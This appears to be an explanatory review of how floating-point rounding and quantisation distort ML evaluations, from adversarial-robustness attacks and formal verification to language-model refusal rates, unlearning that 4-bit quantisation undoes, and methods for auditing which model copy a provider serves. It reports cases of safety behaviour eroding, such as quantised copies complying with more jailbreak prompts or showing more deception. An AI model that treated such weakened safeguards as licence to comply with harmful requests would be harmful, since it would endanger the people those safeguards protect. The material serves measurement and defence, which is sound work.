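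The fault was hard to find because it appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as turning on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work one time and fail the next. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company switched to an exact routine, moved more of the calculation to FP32 and accepted a small loss of speed. It also began running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

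### One model from many providers

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one. Their services may differ in number format, software and hardware. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, tested 19 services that offered OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME 2025 and from 80.5% to 86.2% on a programming test. (The paper's summary gives the AIME gap as 12.5 points, but its table of results shows 9.5.)

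Much of the gap was associated with the number format. Compared with the 13 services that used BF16, the six that used FP8 or sold a faster "turbo" version scored 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025 and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500. Averaging over more samples would not remove a consistent loss like this. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because a provider that sells a cheaper, faster version may have changed other things too.

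Inference software can change a model's score even when the weights and number format are the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared four inference programs on GSM8K, with four requests per batch. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 84.0% and 84.2% in all four. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 78.4% and 78.6% in three, but 74.1% in the fourth, LMDeploy. Answers changing at random between right and wrong would rarely produce a gap that large on a test of 1,319 questions, so LMDeploy probably handles this model in a systematically different way.

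Differences between providers don't always come from arithmetic. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists context limits, added safety filters and quantisation (storing the weights in a shorter format) among the things that vary. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services for Llama 3.1 8B with reference runs in known formats. Groq's output was close to the BF16 reference, while the output of three other providers differed more. Heavy quantisation, a different tokenizer or a different template for arranging the conversation could explain the larger differences.

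Outsiders can sometimes identify the number format a service uses. To convert logits to log-probabilities, the service subtracts the same constant from every logit. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added back, turns all the reported values into numbers that a given format can represent. Twenty values from one request were enough to distinguish FP32, BF16, FP16 and FP8. They found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. The method identifies only the format of the logits, so a service with FP32 logits may still run the rest of the model in a format with fewer bits.

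## Adversarial robustness measured with vanished gradients

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers measure a network's *adversarial robustness* by searching for such changes and counting the images that the network still classifies correctly. The usual search follows the gradient of the loss. If rounding has reduced that gradient to zero, the search fails and a vulnerable network looks robust.

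### How an attack uses the gradient

The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a test image x and repeats one step many times:

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with the brightness of each pixel. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the clip operation keeps every pixel within a set distance of its original value.

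Because the step uses only the gradient's sign, a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ works as well as a gradient of 1. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so the pixel doesn't move. This happens to every pixel if the exponentials of all the wrong classes underflow.

Absorption removes only the correct class's part of the gradient, which can make the attack change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the correct logit at a rate of 3 and every wrong logit at a rate of 1. If the wrong classes have a total probability of r, the gradient is r − 3r = −2r, so the attack should darken the pixel. After absorption, only +r remains, so the attack brightens the pixel and increases the correct logit's lead over the wrong ones.

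A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, regardless of how the attack found the image, but a failure may only mean that the search was poor.

### Defensive distillation

An early defence, *defensive distillation*, owed much of its apparent success to vanished gradients. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same shape, also at T. After training, the second network ran without the division. With T = 100, their attack succeeded on only 0.45% of handwritten digits.

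*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that training had made the second network's logits about 100 times larger, which compensated for the division. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. At that scale, a gap of 5 between two logits becomes 500, far beyond the gap of about 103 at which FP32 exponentials underflow.

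Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient and slightly changed how the attack chose pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, compared with 86% on an undefended network, so the defence had added no protection.

Rounding explained only some of the failed attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner's longer study, reports that dividing the logits by T was enough to make an attack based on the L-BFGS optimiser work. Another attack used the logits directly, so softmax could not make its gradients vanish. It failed because it gave as much weight to very unlikely classes as to likely ones. The fast gradient sign attack still failed after the division, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

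### Later defences with the same weakness

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same problem in a newer defence for CIFAR-10 photographs. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again. They also designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

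DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

If the first class is correct, logits of 20, 10 and 0 give a loss of −0.5, and multiplying all three by 100 doesn't change it. Croce and Hein included this loss in AutoAttack, which has become a standard test. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rescale the logits before every attack step, using the gap between the two largest. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that three defended networks classified correctly. The first network uses the defence that Croce and Hein had examined.

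| Defence | No attack | PGD, standard loss | PGD, rescaled logits | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA training | 83.28% | 47.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

With the standard loss, PGD overstated the first network's robustness by almost 40 points. This error was unusually large. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks attacked under the same limit, rescaling lowered the score by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Yu and colleagues attribute these drops to smaller floating-point errors, but rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, which could improve an attack even in exact arithmetic. In the MMA network, rescaling exposed little of the weakness that AutoAttack found.

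### Networks that seemed to become robust late in training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* that networks can become robust long after their test accuracy has stopped improving. They called this *delayed robustness* and considered it a form of grokking. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist PGD attacks after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. They saw similar gains in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a 12-layer GPT-style language model.

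Their explanation starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and computes a linear function in each. They estimated how many region boundaries lie near an image, a measure they call *local complexity*. Late in training, the boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The function around each image became smoother, which should make small changes to the image less harmful. Adding batch normalisation removed the effect.

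### The MNIST network in FP32 and FP64

Van den Beemt and colleagues repeated the experiment with a four-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Their attack could change each pixel by up to 6% of the full brightness range. Accuracy under PGD again rose sharply late in training. But AutoAttack+, a more thorough version of AutoAttack, fooled the same networks far more often.

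They suspected softmax collapse, so they trained the network with cross-entropy for a million steps in FP32 and again in FP64, and counted the collapsed samples. In FP32, collapse became widespread when the loss became unstable, and accuracy under PGD rose. FP64 prevented most of the collapse, the loss stayed stable, and delayed robustness did not appear. Ten repetitions with different initial weights and training images gave consistent results.

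Training in another format also produces different weights, so this comparison alone does not show that the attack was at fault. The researchers therefore attacked the FP32 network with *ScaledPGD*, which multiplies all the logits by

s = min(1, 20 / (largest logit − smallest logit))

Logits of 300, 150 and 0, for example, become 20, 10 and 0. The exponential of the second class, relative to the first, rises from e^(−150), which underflows in FP32, to e^(−10), or about 0.00005. Scaling does not change the order of the classes, so any image that fools the scaled network also fools the original.

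Accuracy was far lower under ScaledPGD than under ordinary PGD, which shows that much of the apparent robustness came from the ordinary attack failing. The limit of 20 prevents underflow, but absorption can still occur in FP32 when the margin exceeds 16.6. Most samples probably have smaller margins than this after scaling, since the second-highest logit is usually much closer to the highest than the lowest one is.

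### Cases that FP64 did not fix

Delayed robustness also appeared in networks trained with squared error, which has no softmax to collapse. There, Adam caused it by amplifying small gradients. Over 10 million steps, the loss became unstable and test accuracy fell. Many neurons also died, meaning they output zero for every training image.

Two changes to the optimiser prevented all of this: raising Adam's constant ε and using AMSGrad. AMSGrad is a variant of Adam that divides by the largest running average so far, so a long run of tiny gradients cannot make its steps grow.

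| Loss | Training setup | Did accuracy under PGD rise late in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Yes |
| Squared error | Adam, ε = 10⁻⁴ | No |
| Squared error | AMSGrad | No |
| Squared error | Plain gradient descent | No |
| Cross-entropy | Adam, FP32 | Yes |
| Cross-entropy | Adam, FP64 | No |
| Cross-entropy | Plain gradient descent | Yes, along with softmax collapse |

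These runs also cast doubt on the original explanation. Local complexity around the training images fell in the unstable runs but not in the stable ones. A dead neuron contributes no boundary near the training images, so part of the fall may be due to neurons dying rather than boundaries moving.

When ResNet18 was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, FP64 only delayed the rise in accuracy under PGD, because the logits soon grew too large for that format too. Someone who relied on FP64 alone might have concluded that the robustness was real. ScaledPGD left practically no robustness in either format. AutoAttack+ did the same to the ResNets trained with squared error.

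Some of the MNIST networks kept a little robustness even against the stronger attacks. These were the networks whose loss had become unstable, and their advantage shrank as the attack could make larger changes. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that an even stronger attack might succeed, or that the loss spikes might have a regularising effect by killing neurons and leaving an effectively smaller network.

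They conclude that delayed robustness is not grokking, partly because higher precision helps networks grok but suppresses delayed robustness. The evidence is strong for the networks they tested. They expect modern architectures with normalisation to show no delayed robustness under strong attacks, but their experiments did not include the GPT-style model.

### Checking whether robustness is real

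These cases suggest three checks for any surprising gain in robustness. Each can miss a problem that another would find.

| Check | What a large drop in robustness suggests | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attack on the same weights in FP64 | Rounding had damaged the gradients | Logits so large that FP64 fails too |
| Rescale the logits during the attack | The loss had lost its gradient | Failures with other causes, as in the MMA network |
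| Use a stronger attack, including one without gradients | The first attack was too weak, whatever the reason | Weaknesses that the stronger attack also misses |

Counting zeros in the gradient is a quick first test, but it can miss absorption, which may leave a nonzero gradient pointing the wrong way. Retraining in higher precision or with a different optimiser can also help show why the robustness appeared.

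### Rounding in formal verification

Formal verification avoids the weakness of attacks by proving that no change within a given distance can alter a network's answer. But most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs in floating point. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this gap in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) to construct counterexamples to the guarantees of two verifiers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding in the verifier's own calculations can also make it certify too large a distance. The paper's remedy is to compute a lower and an upper bound for every result, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up.

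Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a method that certifies an image as robust if the top logit leads every other logit by more than L × d. The value d is the size of the allowed change, and L is an upper limit on how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. With L = 5 and d = 0.3, the lead must exceed 1.5. L usually overstates the network's sensitivity, so the extra margin might be expected to cover rounding errors.

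Murray found false robustness certificates for three normally trained networks. In FP32 these occurred only for input changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and in FP16 for changes between 0.0004 and 0.009. A search starting from the test images found no false certificates in FP32 for changes of the size used in practice, 0.14 to 0.3.

When Murray altered the networks to magnify their rounding errors, however, at least 24 of 9,549 certificates for MNIST images were false, as were at least 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracy hardly changed. Because the alteration had almost no effect in exact arithmetic, the method could not detect it.

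Murray's solution is to add an allowance for the worst possible rounding error to the required lead. The table gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly and each tool could certify, with and without allowing for FP32 rounding. The FP32 figures for GPUPoly, an existing verifier, are generous because they leave out some of the rounding error.

| Network | Murray's method, exact arithmetic | Murray's method, FP32 | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic | GPUPoly, FP32 |
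|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The two tools measure distance differently, so the fall in each tool's own results is more informative than the difference between the tools. Allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates from either tool in FP64, but in FP16 neither tool could certify anything.

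Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest using a verifier such as α,β-CROWN to check whether the remaining robustness of their MNIST networks is real. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic, so a certificate from it would be good evidence of robustness, but not a proof for the network as it runs in FP32.

The order of addition also matters. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a network can pass verification and still behave differently once deployed, because the hardware adds numbers in a different order or at a different precision. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2025) finds that the order of addition alone can change the predicted class of inputs near a decision boundary, and estimates that ignoring this effect can overstate robustness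 by up to 4.6%.

Another approach is to verify the program itself, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for this with the activation function x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, the function never falls as x rises. In FP32, its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the larger input takes the denominator just above 16, where FP32 values are twice as far apart, and the denominator rounds up by enough to lower the quotient.

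Tools for this kind of verification are not yet reliable. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 small programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

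## What numerical variation means for safety measurements

Most safety tests of language models do not use gradients. Testers send prompts and count how often the model refuses a harmful request or does something dangerous. Rounding can still affect several kinds of result:

- **Refusal rates.** Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its answer. If two of these are nearly tied, a rounding difference can turn a refusal into compliance.
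- **Rare harmful behaviours.** If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no case at all. One extra case in a new setup is therefore very weak evidence of a change.
- **Capability scores near a threshold.** The reasoning model that scored between 36.7% and 53.3% on the same maths test, depending on batch size and GPU count, would pass a 50% threshold in some setups and fail it in others.
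- **Small effects inside a model.** Suppose an experiment raises a logit of 20 by 0.05. BF16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so the recorded change is either 0 or 0.125.

### What an average hides

Suppose a tester gives a model the same 1,000 harmful prompts in two number formats. In the second format, 30 answers change from compliance to refusal and 20 change from refusal to compliance, so the refusal rate rises by 1 percentage point. If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of prompts, the standard error of this difference is

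√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(50 − 0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so the test gives no good evidence that the refusal rate changed, even though 5% of the answers did. A report that gives only the two rates, say 80% and 81%, leaves out how many answers changed. Readers would then have to treat the results as separate samples, with a standard error of 1.8 points, which makes the comparison less precise.

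With a per-prompt record, the tester can identify the 20 harmful requests that the model now answers, repeat them, and check whether they share a topic. The record also shows whether the changes are mostly in one direction. If 45 answers had changed to compliance and 5 to refusal, the share of changed answers would still be 5%, but the refusal rate would have fallen by 4 points, or almost six standard errors.

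The usual significance test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the answers that changed. It calculates the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. That probability is about 20% for a split of 30 to 20 and about four in a billion for a split of 45 to 5.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested models that stored the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in fewer bits. With 4-bit storage, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with 20.2% of the prompts it had previously refused. These percentages imply that 23 refusals became compliance and 16 other answers became refusals. With 3-bit storage, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, but the model complied with 12% of the prompts it had previously refused.

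### Refusals that change with the seed or the batch

Refusals vary even when the weights stay the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 attempts.

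Much of this variation comes from random sampling, but 5 to 12% of the requests also changed label between seeds at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and the seed should make no difference. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 17.6%. Larsen thinks rounding on the GPU is the likely cause.

The judge was also inconsistent. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer five times, but for nine of those requests the judge gave the identical answers different labels. So at least nine of the model's 81 label changes at temperature zero came from the judge.

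Testing each prompt once is fairly reliable with greedy decoding but less so with sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single label matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Labels were least stable on requests for copyrighted text, probably because it is less clear whether the model should refuse them.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the effect of batch size on three small models with greedy decoding. Under automatic scoring, changing the batch altered 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels. A single reviewer then checked 63 candidate changes by hand and found that 17 were real, which lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%. Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors, often because the model had only worded a refusal differently.

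Across 15 models, safety answers were no more fragile than other answers. They changed at rates from zero to 2.39%, depending on the model, and the models whose text changed most with the batch also had the most changes in refusals. In total, 159 answers changed to refusal and 81 to compliance. In a separate experiment that varied which other requests shared the batch, 28 of 31 changes were in the unsafe direction. The direction of change therefore seems to depend on the models and the setup.

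To check whether rounding was responsible, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed earlier. With the standard kernels, 22 labels changed again, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels.

### Separating rounding noise from quantisation

Quantisation can affect safety much more than the batch does. It rounds each stored weight once, and the same rounding errors then affect every answer. More prompts or repeated samples will not average these errors out, because the quantised copy is in practice a slightly different model.

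Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated the two effects in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The study first measured how much the labels change under 8-bit quantization, a perturbation that should hardly matter. The 8-bit copies gave ordinary text almost the same probabilities as the BF16 originals, but 3 to 10% of their answers to harmful requests received a different label. The changes went in both directions, and the overall rate did not shift significantly in any model.

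Two of the 4-bit copies did shift, in opposite directions:

- Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer when the test supplied its first eight tokens. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to a judge model. Human labels gave a larger but less certain increase of 19.4 points.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

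To test whether any disturbance of this size could have caused such shifts, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the 4-bit weights to get the rounding error E. Kaya then built models with E shuffled, replaced by random errors of the same size, reversed in sign, halved or doubled.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, change in harmful answers | Llama-3.2-3B, change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
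| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Shuffled or random errors, average of six models | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Error reversed (−E) | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Reversing the error reversed the sign of both shifts, and a larger error gave a larger shift. The results suggest the particular pattern of rounding errors matters, not just their size. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the three shuffled versions alone lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average.

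Bit width alone therefore cannot predict a copy's safety. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, caused no significant shift in either model, although it changed 11.5 to 15.8% of the labels. The usual quality checks can also miss changes in safety. With half the rounding error, Llama's predictions on ordinary text were almost unchanged, but it already complied with significantly fewer jailbreak prompts.

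Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger changes. In ten of 45 compressed copies, refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points while a standard measure of text quality fell by at most about 2 points or rose. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the 4-bit values. With Q4_K_M, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points.

For Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ, Kadadekar found that refusals fell by 22.7 points, but Kaya found no significant change in compliance. The two studies used different prompts, and their AWQ copies may have had different rounding errors.

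Quantisation affects some safety behaviours more than others. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), 4-bit weights increased both deception and compliance with unsafe requests, and the deception test was more sensitive. The choice of model can matter more than the format. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests. The rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% in FP16, a wider gap than quantisation caused in any one model.

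### Knowledge that returns in a 4-bit model

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantisation can restore this knowledge. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% after conversion to 4 bits. Eight-bit models stayed close to their unquantised versions.

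The researchers explain that unlearning changes the weights so little that most of them round to the same 4-bit values as before. This explanation is incomplete, because even a small change moves some weights across a rounding boundary. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, rounding preserves the average change.

*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traced much of the problem to the training software. Two widely used unlearning programs store weights in BF16 without FP32 master weights, at least on a single GPU. In the models tested, rounding left 83 to 95% of the weights unchanged. The weights that did change were close to zero, where BF16 values are closer together. Some 4-bit formats round nearly all of these small weights to zero both before and after unlearning, which erases the change.

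Switching to stochastic rounding while leaving the other settings alone removed most of the effect. Among models that could still recall some of the text after unlearning, conversion to one 4-bit format raised the verbatim recall score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding, but by only 2.1 points with either stochastic rounding or FP32 master weights. These figures are averages over three training runs per setting.

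Better rounding only partly solves the problem, because larger effective updates can also damage knowledge that the model should keep. Yuan and Yuan recommend adjusting the learning rate at the same time. They also found that the size of the updates affects how much knowledge returns, so the frozen weights only partly explain why it returns.

Other researchers have changed the unlearning method. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) trains the model so that its logits move at least a set distance from their original values, and reports that the forgetting survives 4-bit quantisation. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also kept memorisation low at 4 bits, though one of its four scores rose by 9.4 points. Whatever the method, testing the full-precision model does not show that a 4-bit copy has forgotten the same material.

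### Precision in interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the activations inside a model, so they need to know whether a pattern comes from learning or from floating-point arithmetic. For example, trained models have unusually large activations in a few coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. This was puzzling because, in theory, individual coordinates should have no special meaning. Researchers had reason to suspect rounding, since hardware rounds each coordinate separately.

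Nelson Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023 and ruled it out, along with layer normalisation. They provisionally attributed the pattern to Adam, which also scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

More recently, Kadadekar examined whether activations can reveal a safety problem in a quantised model. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. Across 17 models and compressed copies, Kadadekar found that this direction stayed within 15 degrees of the original (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in copies whose refusal rates had collapsed. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantisation error as others, but this difference did not identify the dangerous copies either.

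Kaya measured how far the activations lay along the refusal direction. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B moved 0.80 towards compliance, which is consistent with its behaviour. But a model with random errors moved 0.66 and a copy in another 4-bit format moved 0.61, and neither gave significantly more harmful answers. These measurements can help explain a shift in behaviour, but they cannot yet replace testing the behaviour directly.

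When an effect is small, researchers can repeat the measurement without the intervention, using a different batch size or FP32, to see how much the result varies. An effect no larger than this variation could be rounding noise. Saving the results in FP32 avoids a second rounding but cannot recover digits the model has already lost.

### Checking which model produced an output

Safety results apply to a service only if it runs the tested model in the tested format. A provider could save money by running a quantised copy instead. An outside auditor with the original weights can check for this by trying to reproduce the provider's answers, but an honest provider's answers may still differ because of batch size or hardware. Du and colleagues warn that an exact replay can also fail if the auditor uses BF16 and the provider uses FP16.

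*DiFR* measures how far an output departs from a trusted copy of the model instead of requiring an exact match. Its main method, Token-DiFR, works like this:

1. The provider declares the model, number format, sampling settings and random seed.
2. For each token, the provider's software adds random noise from the seed to the logits and chooses the token with the highest total. This is a standard way to sample.
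3. The verifier runs the finished text through the trusted copy and adds the same noise.
4. If the verifier would have chosen the same token, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the totals for the verifier's token and the provider's.
5. The verifier limits extreme scores, averages over many tokens and compares the result with scores from honest runs on acceptable hardware.

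Suppose the verifier's totals for two tokens are 10.31 and 10.30, but the provider chose the second. The score is the difference, 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A score of 2 would be much more suspicious. Many small differences can also add up to evidence that the provider used a different number format.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest setups. The method reliably detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. Storing attention keys and values in FP8 is a smaller change, and detecting it usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

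The verifier must decide which numerical differences to accept. For one mixture-of-experts model, an honest run in different software differed from the reference about as much as a run with FP8 keys and values did. Allowing for several types of GPU also made it hard to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The change became detectable again when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, or gave more weight to rare large differences.

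A second method, Activation-DiFR, has the provider send a compressed record of the model's activations. Activations differ even when the chosen tokens match, so two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the record shows only that the model processed the text, so a provider could generate the text some other way and then run it through the right model.

| Method | What the provider must share | Main limitation |
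|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Text and random seed | Small changes need thousands of tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | Text and compressed activations | Does not check how the provider chose the tokens |
| Comparing the distribution of answers | Text only | Many different ways of generating text can pass |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof of the computation | About 2,600 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model in one system |

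Greedy decoding has no random noise, so anyone can already use Token-DiFR to check a service that offers an open-weight model. Checking a closed model requires access to its weights.

### What a report should state

A safety report should give enough detail for readers to tell whether its results apply to the model they use.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weight format and quantisation method | Two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently |
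| Format of activations, stored keys and values, and logits | Each can change answers even if the weights stay the same |
| Software versions, GPU type and number of GPUs | They affect the order of sums and where rounding occurs |
| Batch size and whether kernels are batch-invariant | Other requests in the batch can change an answer |
| Temperature, seeds and number of repeats | Readers need them to judge the random variation |
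| Judge model, settings and error rate | Some apparent changes come from the judge |
| Number of answers that changed in each direction | The average can hide changes that cancel out |
| Whether users receive the tested format | Results may not carry over to another copy |

Larsen is a useful model for reporting most of these details. Its configuration table lists the software versions, GPU, batch size, seeds and judge settings, and shows that the deterministic options were off, but it omits the number format of the weights.

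The number of answers sampled per prompt should depend on the temperature. Larsen found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority label at least 97% of the time at temperature zero, and three answers did so at 0.3. At 0.7 and above, three were too few to reach 97%. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting error bars and the average answer length as well as the mean score.

Testing every combination of settings would take a lot of compute. Kadadekar suggests checking quantisation first, because it usually has the larger effect, and then the batch settings used in deployment. For a quantised model, Kaya recommends a paired comparison with the original, plus a second comparison using, for example, an 8-bit copy, to show how many labels change even when the average does not.

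A developer who releases weights can publish a cryptographic hash of the tested files, as Kaya did for the original models, so users can confirm they have the same copy. For a hosted model, the developer can run part of the safety test on the servers that customers use and repeat it after changes to the software, hardware or number format.
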